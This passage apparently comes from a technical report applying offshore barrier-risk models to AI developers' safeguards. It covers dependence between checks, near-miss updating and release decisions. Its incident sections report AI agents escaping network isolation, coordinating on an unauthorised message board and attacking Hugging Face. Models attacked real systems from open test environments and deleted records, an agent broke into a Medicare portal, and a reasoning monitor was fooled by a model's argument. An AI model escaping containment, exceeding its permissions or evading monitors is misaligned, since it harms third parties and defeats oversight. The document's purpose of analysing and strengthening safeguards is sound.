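The factors also form two levels. Each factor that acts directly on basic events depends on one management factor above it. For example, time pressure depends on the management of tasks, and technical documentation depends on the management of information. Before seeing any evidence about time pressure, the analyst expects it to be about as good or bad as the management of tasks.

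A *beta distribution* describes what the analyst believes about the hidden state. (The name has nothing to do with β.) It has two parameters, *a* and *b*, which behave like counts of bad and good observations, and its average is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Suppose an audit has established that the management of tasks is average, or 0.42, and that time pressure usually stays within about 0.1 of its management factor. The update then goes as follows:

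1. The starting belief is worth 0.417 × 0.583 / 0.1² − 1 = 23.3 observations. Dividing them so that the average is 0.417 gives *a* = 9.7 and *b* = 13.6.
2. The analyst scores time pressure at E (0.75), with a standard deviation of 0.05. This is worth 0.75 × 0.25 / 0.05² = 75 observations, of which 56.25 are bad and 18.75 good.
3. Adding them gives *a* = 66.0 and *b* = 32.3, so the new average is 66.0/98.3 = 0.67, halfway between D and E.

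The standard deviation of 0.05 follows Vatn's default, which sets the variance of the score at a quarter of the variance between the two levels. If the E came from a vague survey with a standard deviation of 0.1, it would count as only 18.75 observations, and the result would be 0.57, slightly better than a D.

This adjustment makes sense when a score rests on a handful of survey answers. But if the calendars show that half of the evaluations left too little time for the second check, a good opinion of the managers is a poor reason to lower the score. The management level is most useful for factors without any evidence of their own. BORA's analysts assumed that anything the audits did not cover was average, while Risk_OMT would give a badly managed company a worse starting point.

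The update formula can also produce a better estimate from worse evidence. Under the vague-survey assumptions, replacing the E with an F gives an average of 0.54. The formula counts scores near either end of the scale as fewer observations, so the F counts as only 7.6 observations. Analysts can avoid this problem by averaging the expected value and the score, weighting each by its precision. If the two are equally precise, the average is 0.58 for an E and 0.67 for an F.

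### From the hidden state to a probability

Risk_OMT converts the weighted sum of the states into a probability by interpolating between the lowest, average and highest values. For an event that the worst conditions make five times as likely, linear interpolation gives a Q of 2.7 for a state of 0.67, compared with BORA's 3.67 for an E. Part of the difference arises because Risk_OMT places E closer to the middle of its scale. In the course notes, Vatn recommends geometric interpolation, where equal steps multiply the probability by the same factor, if the highest probability is more than ten times the lowest. Geometric interpolation gives a Q of 2.0 in this example.

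The notes also contain a single geometric curve from the lowest probability to the highest. With limits at one fifth of the average and five times the average, this curve gives only 0.76 of the average when every factor scores C. The result should equal the average, so setting every score to C in the spreadsheet will reveal the mistake.

Risk_OMT has a more serious gap for human checks. It separates skipping a task from doing it badly, and it divides bad execution into mistakes, slips and deliberate violations. Vatn provides influencing factors for all three but none for skipping the task. The 2024 notes still have this gap. Skipped checks cause much of the risk in the running example, so an analyst who adopts Risk_OMT has to keep BORA's factors for those events or treat a skipped check as a violation.

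### Management decisions and conditions that reinforce each other

The upper level lets an analyst estimate the effect of a management decision that changes several conditions at once. In the example, time pressure and staffing both reached E after the developer began releasing models faster. If managers slowed the releases enough to return both to C, the frequency with dependence would fall from 0.090 to 0.023. Changing only the management score would understate the reduction, because the existing scores for time pressure and staffing describe the old way of working. Vatn therefore shifts the scores of all the factors below the one that management intends to improve.

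Bad conditions may also do more harm together than separately. A rushed engineer can ask a colleague to take over if the team is well staffed, but not if it is short of people. BORA's weighted average doesn't capture this effect. Risk_OMT lets the analyst define a group of two or three factors that receive extra weight when all of them score worse than C. The extra weight grows in proportion until all of them score F.

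For "the second engineer skips the check", staffing and time pressure are both E and supervision is D. On Risk_OMT's scale with straight lines, the probability is 0.15. If the panel sets the extra weight for staffing and time pressure at half their ordinary weight, each counts a third more, because both are at E, two-thirds of the way from C to F. The probability then rises to 0.21. If all three factors were F, it would be 0.34, which exceeds the experts' worst possible value of 0.25. Vatn accepts such results as cautious, but an analyst who wants the experts' limit to hold should cap them at 0.25.

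The sources give no data on the size of the extra weight. Unless a company's records show that weeks that are both rushed and understaffed are worse than the separate effects suggest, it is probably better to leave the weight out and mention the possible combined effect beside the result.

### Full networks, hybrids and hybrid causal logic

Two-level models of this kind are *Bayesian networks*. Arrows connect uncertain quantities, and each quantity has a table giving the probability of each of its states for every combination of states of the quantities that point to it. Evidence about one quantity then updates the probabilities of the others. The methods differ in how much of the risk analysis they include in the network.

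A full Bayesian network contains the fault trees and the barrier diagram as well as the factors. In principle this is the most accurate approach, but the Risk_OMT project found it impossible because the available software ran into memory and time limits. The hybrid version keeps only the factors in the network. It calculates an expected probability for each basic event and puts these probabilities into ordinary fault trees.

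This shortcut repeats the error from the example of the rushed weeks. Suppose the analyst knows only that time pressure in the bad year is equally likely to be C or F. Leaving β out for simplicity, the frequency is 0.015 at C and 0.075 at F, an average of 0.045. The hybrid averages each basic event's probability first and then multiplies, which gives 0.038. In the course notes, Vatn warns that the hybrid underestimates the risk in this way whenever one uncertain factor affects several probabilities. The error here is about 15%, which is small compared with the effect of β or the choice of limits. An analyst can avoid it without a network by running the spreadsheet once for each possible state of the factor and averaging the results.

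*Hybrid causal logic* connects a Bayesian network to the fault trees and calculates them together, which preserves the dependence between events that share a cause. Its developers concentrated on aviation, but Røed, Mosleh and colleagues (2009), in *On the use of the hybrid causal logic method in offshore risk*, applied it to BORA's case of wrongly fitted flanges, with nine basic events behind three barriers. They explain that an exact answer requires special algorithms, because running separate programs for the network and the trees loses the dependence between basic events.

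The main obstacle is the amount of input required. In the flange case, the quality of the leak test depends on four other factors. Each of the five has six possible states, so the table for the leak test needs 6⁵, or 7,776, probabilities. Røed and colleagues reduce this to a few judgements. Experts weight the four factors and estimate how much more likely an excellent leak test is than an average one when all four are excellent. A formula then fills in the table, giving lower probabilities to states further from the weighted average of the four.

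The simplest version of the formula treats deviations in either direction alike, so it makes excellent work by an untrained crew under bad management as likely as terrible work by a well-trained crew under good management. Most experts would reject this. Røed and colleagues describe a correction, but it makes the method more complicated. They call the approach resource-intensive even with the shortcut.

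| Approach | What it adds | What the analyst needs |
|---|---|---|
| BORA with β | Direct dependence between two checks | A spreadsheet and four dependence scores |
| Hybrid Risk_OMT | Uncertain and missing scores, management level | A short program; for each factor, a judgement of how reliable its score is and, for the lower level, how closely it follows management |
| Hybrid causal logic | Uncertain factors shared by several barriers | Specialised software and a probability table for every factor |
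| Full Bayesian network | Everything in one model | The same tables and more computing capacity than the Risk_OMT project had |

DNV, a Norwegian company that carries out risk analyses for industry, reviewed its own experience with such networks in *Bayesian Networks in DNV* (Næss and Hanea, 2013). The review found them helpful for estimating specific probabilities without good historical data and for decisions that need rapid updates. But the number of probabilities grows exponentially with the number of connections, and customers may find it hard to follow where the probabilities came from. Næss and Hanea were unsure whether a network could replace a complete risk analysis and thought the benefits might not justify the effort. More recently, Bouafia, Bougofa and Chakhrit (2025), in *BORA-BN, an integrated approach for risk assessment in the process industry*, converted BORA into a Bayesian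 network to address its limits in handling dependence and uncertainty.

Data could eventually replace some of the judgements. Vatn shows how to estimate the weights and limits by regression if a company has recorded its scores and its numbers of jobs and failures over several periods. With four factors, the company would need at least six periods to estimate the values and check the fit, and many more for a reliable result. An AI developer that scores itself every quarter would wait years, and its systems would have changed in the meantime. Even good data can't separate an inaccurate score from a loose connection with management, because only the sum of the two variances can be estimated.

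Haugen and colleagues object to sophisticated models of poorly understood mechanisms. This is a good reason not to fill in 7,776 probabilities for an AI developer's review queue, but a weaker reason to leave out β. Leaving out dependence amounts to setting β to zero, which is the least plausible value for two colleagues who share an office and a checklist. A reasonable compromise is to use BORA's scores, add β wherever one person checks another's work, and repeat the calculation with a low and a high value of β.

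### Correlated safeguards in AI deployments

AI safeguards can depend on each other in a way that has no close counterpart offshore, because a developer can build several of them from the same model. Suppose an agent, the monitor that reads its logs and the classifier that screens its output are all built from one base model. Because they learned from much the same text, a disguise that gets past one may well get past the others, so they correspond to a single crew in Risk_OMT.

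Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that safeguards can share causes of failure, but it is mostly indirect. The high-risk vulnerabilities in Anthropic's classifier tests show that one attack can defeat both a classifier and the model's trained refusals. Without a separate failure rate for each, it is unknown how strongly the two depend on each other. Related models also don't always behave alike, since the Claude models in *BioFirewall* had very different refusal rates.

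Code review may be a more common example. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI reviewers became common as engineers wrote more of their code with AI. If the same model writes and reviews a change, the reviewer may share the misunderstanding that caused the error, though the study did not measure whether this happened. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) discusses the general problem of where the "arithmetic of independence" fails for layered defences.

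Risk_OMT's weights describe people, and nobody appears to have tested them on software. A developer can instead measure the dependence between two monitors by planting flaws. Suppose it plants 200, the first monitor misses 20, and the second misses 30, including 12 that the first also misses. If the monitors were independent, they would both miss about 3. The second monitor misses 12 of the 20 flaws that get past the first, or 0.60, compared with 0.15 overall. Solving 0.60 = β + (1 − β) × 0.15 gives β = 0.53. With only 20 cases, the 95% interval for β runs from about 0.25 to 0.78, but even at the low end the monitors are too dependent for their miss rates to be multiplied.

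The planted flaws should be disguised in several ways. If all 200 are easy to recognise, the monitors will miss only a few by accident, so they may appear independent. The developer will then learn nothing about the difficult cases where a shared weakness would matter.

A human reviewer who sees a monitor's verdict of "no problem found" before opening the log may read the log less carefully, and so miss the same flaws as the monitor. A developer can test this by hiding the monitor's verdict from half of the reviewers until they have recorded their own, then comparing how often each group misses the flaws that the monitor missed. The difference between the two rates would measure the effect directly.

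Using one outside contractor for several kinds of testing creates a different problem. If the contractor tests both the classifier and the network test with an outdated list of attacks, both will appear better than they are. The risk estimate will then be too low even if the barriers fail independently, because both average miss rates are underestimated. If each true miss rate is three times the estimate, the true product is nine times the estimated one. If the contractor also sets up the test environments, one faulty template can leave the connection open at every developer that uses it. The incidents involving testing contractors make this more than a theoretical concern.

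A contractor that works for several developers may also find problems that no single company would, so using a different contractor for each safeguard has a drawback. A developer can instead keep one contractor and have someone outside it test a sample of each safeguard with attacks that the contractor has not seen. If the outside tester finds three times as many misses, the developer should correct both averages before calculating anything else.

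## Testing the analysis against real incidents

Real events can contradict a finished analysis. Barriers may fail more often than the analyst estimated, accidents may start in ways the analyst did not include, and investigators may blame conditions to which the analyst gave no weight. The outcome itself is usually too rare to reveal these errors. If the estimate of 0.090 open connections a year is right, there is a 91% chance of a year without one. If the true figure is five times as high, the chance is still 64%. The analyst therefore has to test the analysis against other organisations' accidents and the company's own near misses.

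### How the offshore models have fared

More than twenty years after BORA began, there is little evidence that models of this kind predict leaks. Gran, Bye and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluation of the Risk OMT model for maintenance work*, assessed Risk_OMT for work on major process equipment. This was not an independent test, because at least four of the eight authors had helped to develop BORA or Risk_OMT.

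The later review, *Quantitative risk modelling in the offshore petroleum industry*, compared ORIM, BORA and Risk_OMT with a large set of leaks from the Norwegian sector to identify the models' weaknesses. Its summary does not claim that the models forecast leaks successfully. It recommends further work to include each installation's technical and non-technical conditions in a "more comprehensive and defensible way", which suggests that the existing models did not include them comprehensively or defensibly enough.

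Risk_OMT covers only leaks that arise from people's work on the plant. *Risk Model applied to Non-operational Hydrocarbon Leaks on Offshore Installations* (2015), a master's thesis, examined 25 leaks in Norway, the UK and the USA that came from technical degradation or design error. These leaks had their own influencing factors, some common to all kinds of degradation and others specific to one kind. The thesis proposes adding these factors to Risk_OMT but leaves their verification to later work. Technical failures caused 31% of the leaks in BORA's own sample, so a Risk_OMT estimate that matched a platform's total leak count would do so by coincidence.

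The factors are also hard to measure, which makes it difficult to interpret a mismatch like the one between the favourable staff scores and the leak record in BORA's second case study.

A proper test would involve scoring many platforms and then counting their leaks over time. Suppose ten platforms with good scores leak 0.3 times a year each, and ten with bad scores leak twice as often. In one year, we would expect about 3 leaks in the first group and 6 in the second. If the scores were unrelated to leaks, chance would still produce a split at least that uneven in the predicted direction about a quarter of the time. After five years, the expected counts are 15 and 30, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about 2% of the time. No such test appears to have been published. There are too few frontier AI developers to provide a large enough sample, and their systems change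 too quickly for a five-year test.

### Coding an incident

The analyst can still check whether the diagrams and factors fit past accidents. For each incident, the analyst records the initiating event, which barriers failed, which were absent, and the organisational factors that the investigators name. As with BORA's leak reports, two people should do this separately and compare their results.

An absent barrier needs its own entry because an incident in which a classifier was switched off, for example, provides no evidence of how often that classifier misses an attack. A factor should count as "named" only if the investigators connect it to the incident. If they only announce an improvement, the better entry is "implied by the fix", since companies also fix weaknesses that played no part in the incident.

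### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation were not supposed to have internet access, but they gained it through a shared service that supplied software packages. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into production systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The three investigators came from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research.

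OpenAI describes several earlier opportunities to intervene in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026):

| Date | What people at OpenAI learned | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not recognise the board's significance |
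| 27 June | A monitoring alert led responders to the evaluation | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the package service | OpenAI took the service offline and restricted access; cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data were affected |
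| 19 July | An alert revealed further activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July and stopped the evaluation |

The network isolation failed because it blocked direct connections but left open the route through the shared service, so the failure belongs in the functionality branch of a fault tree. The safety classifiers were absent on purpose because the evaluation measured what the models could do without them. Also absent was monitoring of the agents' written reasoning, which OpenAI had concentrated on internal coding work rather than research runs.

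The decision of 27 June is harder to code. One coder might call it a human error, since trained people misjudged the evidence. Another might call the barrier inadequate, since no clear rule required a stop. OpenAI's planned changes support the second reading. They include severity levels that trigger escalation, clearer authority to halt an activity, and an expectation that staff will pause a run if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. If the coders choose "human error", the natural remedy is training, which would not have given the on-call staff a rule to follow.

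OpenAI documents communication better than any other organisational factor. It reports that what one team saw in May did not reach the leaders who needed it in July. OpenAI doesn't say how many people were on call on 27 June, how many other alerts they were handling, or whether anyone was waiting for the evaluation's results.

The independent investigation can't fill this gap. Wijk and colleagues concentrated on 7 to 13 July, a period that OpenAI chose, according to Fortune (2026). Their scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation process and its planned remedies. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings, but it bases this on OpenAI's report, so OpenAI remains the only source for the account of the on-call decision.

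### Anthropic's open test environments

Anthropic's incidents closely resemble the running example. An outside partner built environments for cybersecurity evaluations and mistakenly left the internet connection open. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, and they then attacked real systems. In one case, 15 outside computers installed a malicious package. In another, a model downloaded a company's user data in bulk and deleted records.

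Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one barrier, the environment's configuration. The missing layers included a process to verify that an environment was sealed, explicit limits in the instructions, and monitoring that could intervene during a run. Automated reviewers had mostly read only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. The missing verification corresponds to the second engineer's check and the network test in the running example.

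Detection was slow. A letter from US Rep. Casar's office notes that an incident in April went undetected for about three months, and that Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. In a later alignment assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, which it found only in August.

Anthropic identifies the organisational cause as a gap in what its safety programme covered. In April it had begun a company-wide security effort and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. That effort missed evaluations, and "third-party evaluations above all". The company had people and management attention available but had not directed them at this barrier, so a good score for security staffing would have concealed the problem.

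Anthropic does mention excessive workload, but for a different barrier, the review of training environments. By spring 2026, staff were creating environments faster than the company could vet them, and human reviewers wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about flawed ones. During a freeze of about a month, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. It suspects that such flaws taught the models to pursue tasks recklessly and so contributed to the incidents. The analyst should therefore link workload to the environment review and not to the unverified internet connection, for which Anthropic has not reported it as a factor.

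Codes also need dates, because the interpretation of an incident can change. On 30 July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and had been willing to cause harm to finish the task. The open connection is still the initiating event, but the model's own restraint now counts as a barrier that failed. METR has agreed to investigate independently, initially for eight weeks. METR's 5 November report on Anthropic is a separate study of AI-assisted research, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out. By early December, no findings on the incidents appeared to be public.

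Anthropic also ran several monitors on the incident transcripts to see which would have helped. One released model's cyber classifiers would have blocked all three incidents that Anthropic had studied in depth. By the method used earlier for clean test records, three successes in three trials show only that the miss rate is probably below 63%. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning missed one of the three because it accepted the model's mistaken argument that the environment was simulated. This is direct evidence of a shared cause, since the same argument led both the model's restraint and the monitor to fail.

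### A missing filter and an unclear boundary

Some barriers are missing for a long time before anyone notices. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a disclosure in Anthropic's August risk report that the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on conversations with contractors for eleven months, until April 2026. This matches the basic event "the developer never switched it on for this product". The 133 million conversations measure how much traffic lacked the barrier, but we can't estimate a failure frequency from them because they don't show how many people in that traffic wanted a weapon.

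The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, ran tests with the internet connection deliberately open. Models from both Anthropic and OpenAI took unauthorised actions outside the test. OpenAI reports that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and could not use the internet, which UK AISI considers a possible contributing cause. The relevant factor here is the quality of the instructions, and even a perfect network test would not have prevented these actions.

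### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent with the task of researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June (19 June in Australia). It retrieved data that were not public. OpenAI said that it found no access to patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from nearly 100 pages of messages that a minister released to parliament on 23 November:

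- By 12 August, up to 54 days after the breach, OpenAI's security team had documented it during a review of past runs.
- On 10 September, 29 days later, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public.
- Almost 36 hours after that, the agency's staff found the email in a daily sweep of the inbox.
- The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email.

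The agent lacked a public model's usual safeguards, and the portal's defences failed. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the breach might have gone undiscovered without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Detection was therefore weak at both organisations.

Kwon gave two reasons for the 29-day delay. The company wanted to understand more of the facts first, and, as KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports, staff treated the breach as a technical matter to raise with technical counterparts. These reasons suggest that poor communication and the lack of a firm rule on notification contributed to the delay. OpenAI has since said it will notify affected parties even with incomplete information, and it reported a later case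 in New South Wales within 48 hours.

Most of the public criticism concerned the late notice, but the delay before the breach was recorded may have been nearly twice as long as the delay in reporting it afterwards. A notification rule can't shorten the first delay. Kwon told the hearing that an alarm now sounds if a model in training uses the internet in an unintended way. In a barrier diagram, the alarm and the notification rule limit the harm at different points, so the analyst should estimate them separately.

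### Checking the diagram and the factors

Of the incidents described here, only Anthropic's four began with the running example's initiating event, an environment that someone left connected by mistake. In the Hugging Face case, the agents got out through a permitted service, so they could have escaped even if the engineers had completed every check of the direct connection correctly. In the UK AISI tests, the connection was intentional. An analyst who presented the running example as the whole risk of harm from evaluations would have left out most of these events, much as Risk_OMT leaves out corrosion. Covering them requires at least two more diagrams, one for an agent that breaks out of a sealed environment and another for an agent that exceeds its authority in an open one.

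The factors are harder to check because the accounts leave so many of them out:

| Factor | Hugging Face | Anthropic's evaluations | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required checks and monitoring | Named | Named | Implied by the fix |
| Procedures and authority to act | Implied by the fix | Named (limits missing from the instructions) | Named (no firm rule on notification) |
| Communication | Named | Silent | Named |
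| Workload | Silent | Named only for the review of training environments | Silent |
| Staffing | Silent | Silent on who oversaw the partner | Silent |
| Time pressure | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Supervision | Silent | Silent | Silent |

"Silent" means that a factor's rating is unknown, which is different from a rating of C. If time pressure in the running example were actually at E, entering a C would understate the calculated risk by about 70%. Reducing a factor's weight because no investigator mentioned it would be even worse.

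These omissions partly reflect what investigators set out to learn. The Decoder lists questions that METR wants independent investigations to answer, such as which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed, and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour. The answers can explain why a model attacked, but they may not explain why a person let a run continue. An analyst who can influence an investigation's terms should also request the on-call rota, the number of alerts on that shift, and the date the evaluation results were due.

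### Why the incidents can't supply failure rates

There are few independent cases. The Hugging Face attack involved about 700 agents, but they shared discoveries on one message board and exploited the same weaknesses, so the attack counts as one event in a barrier analysis. Anthropic's four incidents comprise seven evaluation runs, but four of those runs attacked the same target in the same evaluation, and one partner built all the environments. These runs are good evidence that a particular weakness existed, but we can infer little from them about how common it is elsewhere.

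**Companies decide much of what becomes public.** Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had not disclosed an earlier incident, in which a swarm of its agents hijacked a German wiki, until Reuters wrote about it. Unnamed employees said executives had pressed them to keep quiet, while OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured them. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reported that OpenAI conceded the industry has no clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

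Outside reviewers also work under restrictions. OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report by Wijk and colleagues, who say they noted any redaction that removed something important to their conclusions. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could veto publication, but made no redactions. Reviewers who see only a company's own report can test its reasoning but can't discover an incident that the company left out.

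**The number of known incidents depends on how hard people look.** OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations of security incidents involving its agents. It was reviewing runs back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). A chart of incidents by date of discovery would show a sudden rise in summer 2026, although some happened months earlier. Analysts should plot incidents by date of occurrence and note which periods investigators have searched.

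**The right denominator is usually missing.** Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations that might have had internet access and found three incidents involving six runs, or about 4 runs in 100,000. It later searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and confirmed a total of seven runs, or about 1.5 in 100 million. The two rates differ by a factor of nearly 3,000. The running example needs a different rate, which is the number of wrongly connected environments divided by the number that engineers set up.

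**Hindsight makes failures look more obvious than they were.** Suppose an on-call team handles 400 alerts in a year, four of which call for a stop, and the team gets one of those four wrong. Its failure rate is 25% on those four alerts and 0.25% on all 400. OpenAI's account gives neither rate, so the decision of 27 June could have come from a careless team or from a careful one dealing with hundreds of false alarms.

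Tests of new safeguards on old incidents have a similar weakness. OpenAI says that its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but the developers of the monitoring knew what they were looking for. A fairer test would use incidents they had not seen.

### Updating from near misses

A near miss here means that the initiating event happened, at least one barrier failed, and a later barrier stopped the sequence. Near misses are more common than accidents, and they show barriers succeeding as well as failing.

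Halim (2019), in *Cumulative Risk Assessment to Analyze Increased Risk Due to Impaired Barriers*, developed a way to use incidents and near misses to assess risk offshore. Halim first coded contributing factors, such as procedural deviation and inadequate communication, in 137 fires on the US Outer Continental Shelf to get general data on how often each factor recurs. Halim then updated the data with near misses from a single facility and entered the factors into a Bayesian network to calculate how likely each barrier was to fail.

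The rates in the general data changed over time. Fires involving design flaws or inadequate job safety analysis became less frequent, but most other factors recurred more and more often. Halim described these trends with a power law, in which the expected number of occurrences by time *t* is proportional to *t* raised to some power *k*. A *k* of 1 means a constant rate, and a higher *k* means a rising one. If a factor contributes to 4 events in the first year and *k* is 1.5, the expected total after two years is 4 × 2^1.5, or about 11, so the second year brings about 7 events, compared with 4 at a constant rate. An AI developer whose models and staff change every few months should be at least as wary of assuming a constant rate.

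Halim's case study demonstrates the calculation, not its accuracy, because it doesn't compare the forecasts with later fires. The principle is still sound, and a developer can apply a simple version in a spreadsheet. For the bad year in the running example, the model predicts where the open connections will end:

| What happens to an open connection | Times a year if the checks are independent | Times a year with β |
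|---|---|---|
| Engineer finds it in the self-check | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Second engineer finds it | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Network test finds it | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| Nobody finds it and the evaluation starts | 0.049 | 0.090 |

Suppose the network test finds three open connections that year, and no evaluation is known to have started with a connection open. We learn almost nothing from the absence of accidents, but we can use the three near misses to compare the models. The chance of three or more would be about 2% if the checks were independent, and about 8% if we use β to account for dependence. The model with dependence therefore fits better, though it also seems to underestimate the risk.

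To update the estimate, the analyst decides how many years of observation the model's prediction is worth:

updated rate = (prediction × years it is worth + near misses observed) / (years it is worth + years observed)

If the prediction with β is given the same weight as two years of data, the updated rate is (0.99 × 2 + 3) / (2 + 1), or 1.66 near misses a year. The network test misses 0.083 of the open connections that reach it, so there are 0.083/0.917, or 0.09, accidents for every near miss. Multiplying the two raises the estimate from 0.090 to 0.15 accidents a year. The estimate would be 0.18 with a weight of one year and 0.12 with a weight of five. The analyst should choose this weight before seeing the data.

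Records of successful checks can then show which barrier is responsible. If the second engineer found three other open connections that year, six had reached that check and three got past it. That failure rate of 0.50 is close to the 0.51 that the model predicts with β. But the model predicted that only about two open connections would reach the second engineer, so the problem arose before that check. Engineers are either leaving the connection open more often than the analyst assumed or catching it less often in their self-checks. Without a record of the three successes, the analyst would probably have blamed the second engineer.

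The developer also has to count how often each check took place. Suppose the logs show that the network test ran on only 120 of the 200 environments. Three detections in 120 tests suggest that about two of the other 80 environments also had an open connection, if they were otherwise similar. No other check would have caught those two before the evaluation started, so they would be unnoticed accidents, and the estimate of 0.15 a year would be far too low. The developer can check for such accidents by searching the network records of those 80 runs.

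Near-miss records can be biased because they depend on people writing things down. An engineer who notices an open connection during the self-check will probably close it without recording it. If a manager then asks for every case to be logged, the number of recorded near misses will rise even if nothing else has changed. Automatic records, such as those of the network test, are less affected by this, so the analyst should base the update on them and use the engineers' reports mainly to learn why the connection was open.

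## Using the results to decide on release, staffing and audits

An estimate of 0.090 open connections a year is good enough for choosing between two safeguards, but far too uncertain to prove that a deployment is safe. How firm the numbers must be depends on the decision:

| Decision | What the numbers have to show | Errors that don't matter |
|---|---|---|
| Which safeguard to improve in one sequence | The order of the measures | Any that raise or lower every option equally |
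| Which of two sequences gets more staff | How much more harm one causes than the other | Any smaller than the gap between them |
| What to audit first | Which doubtful inputs change the result most | Most errors in the total |
| Whether to release under a fixed limit on risk | That the upper end of the range is below the limit | Only those the range already covers |

### Ranking measures and planning audits

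Ziosi and colleagues say risk management can be used to rank risk-reduction efforts. Ranking works well even with weak data. If engineers leave the connection open in 5% of set-ups instead of 1%, every estimate in the earlier comparison of measures becomes five times as high, but the order stays the same.

The ranking of measures can change when one measure alters the effect of another. Adding staff to the second check reduces the risk by only 6% while one team runs both checks, but by 15% once the developer has moved the second check to another team. The analyst should therefore recalculate the ranking after choosing each measure.

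Delays and extra work can also justify choosing a lower-ranked measure. Relieving time pressure is the most effective measure, but it may delay a release. Moving the second check to another team adds working time. If engineers who don't know the network need an extra half-hour for each of the 200 checks, that adds 100 hours a year.

Comparing two different sequences requires more reliable estimates. Suppose a new engineer could either halve the 0.090 open connections a year or prevent a tenth of the estimated 0.02 dangerous answers a year that reach customers. The first option prevents 0.045 events a year and the second 0.002, so the second is better only if a dangerous answer does more than about 22 times as much harm as an open connection. Many managers would say it does, but they can't confirm this from the barrier diagrams.

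For audits, the analyst looks for inputs that strongly affect the result but have little evidence behind them. An error in the time pressure score distorts the result far more than an error in the work practice score, so an auditor with only one day should spend it checking the calendars.

### Showing that the risk is below a limit

Suppose the developer has decided to accept at most 0.1 open connections a year. It hasn't shown that it meets this limit. The estimate of 0.090 is below 0.1, but the update from near misses gave 0.15, the stricter SPAR-H rule for dependence gave 0.11 before that update, and an initial error rate of 5% would give 0.45.

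It would take 30 years without an open connection to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1 a year, so adding a margin is usually quicker than waiting for evidence. If a further automatic barrier detects the open connection in 30 out of 30 representative trials, its miss rate is probably below 10%, which would reduce even a rate of 0.45 a year to 0.045. This works only if the new barrier doesn't share a weakness with the existing network test.

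A limit also has to cover all the sequences together. Ten sequences that each produce 0.09 unwanted outcomes a year would together produce 0.9 a year, although each is below a limit of 0.1.

### Numerical limits or fixed requirements

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, whose lead author works at SaferAI, argues for numerical limits. It proposes that developers model risk scenarios, independent experts audit their risk models, and regulators compare the results with existing limits on tolerable risk. Such a limit makes society's tolerance for risk explicit before anyone knows which company will exceed it. Capability tests don't do this, since two developers may have equally capable AI models but very different safeguards.

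Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, argue that calculating total risk is impractical for systems built on language models. The calculation multiplies the frequency of each possible adverse event by its consequences, then adds up the results. Nobody can list all the events for such a new and complex technology, and adversaries who adapt make the frequencies even harder to estimate. Gutfraind and Bier recommend drawing on more than 100 strategies from other fields, such as safety margins, fail-safe designs and gradual release, which don't require probabilities.

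The evidence for their catalogue is limited. In one project to reduce false answers from a language model, reviewers judged 15% of the strategies to be highly promising and new to the project, but this judgement does not show that the strategies reduce risk. Gutfraind and Bier also accept that probabilistic methods may lead to more cost-effective measures as data accumulate.

Some requirements without probabilities are *deterministic*, meaning a design either meets them or doesn't. Ziosi and colleagues give the example "no single failure shall cause loss of life". OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a similar rule for research networks, under which the compromise of one workload or supporting service must not by itself open a route to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) goes further and says that responsible frontier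 training should have no live internet access.

An inspector can check such rules without agreeing on any probabilities, but a system can satisfy them while its risk rises. The running example passes a single-failure test because three barriers have to fail after the engineer's error. It also passed in the bad year, when the calculated risk was eleven times the average.

Deterministic and probabilistic approaches therefore work best together. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* found both in all five fields it examined: nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. It recommends deterministic guarantees against the worst events, but warns that current AI models are too opaque to support strong guarantees. For now, a developer can apply fixed rules most easily to the networks and permissions around a model, and use probabilities for classifiers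 and human checks.

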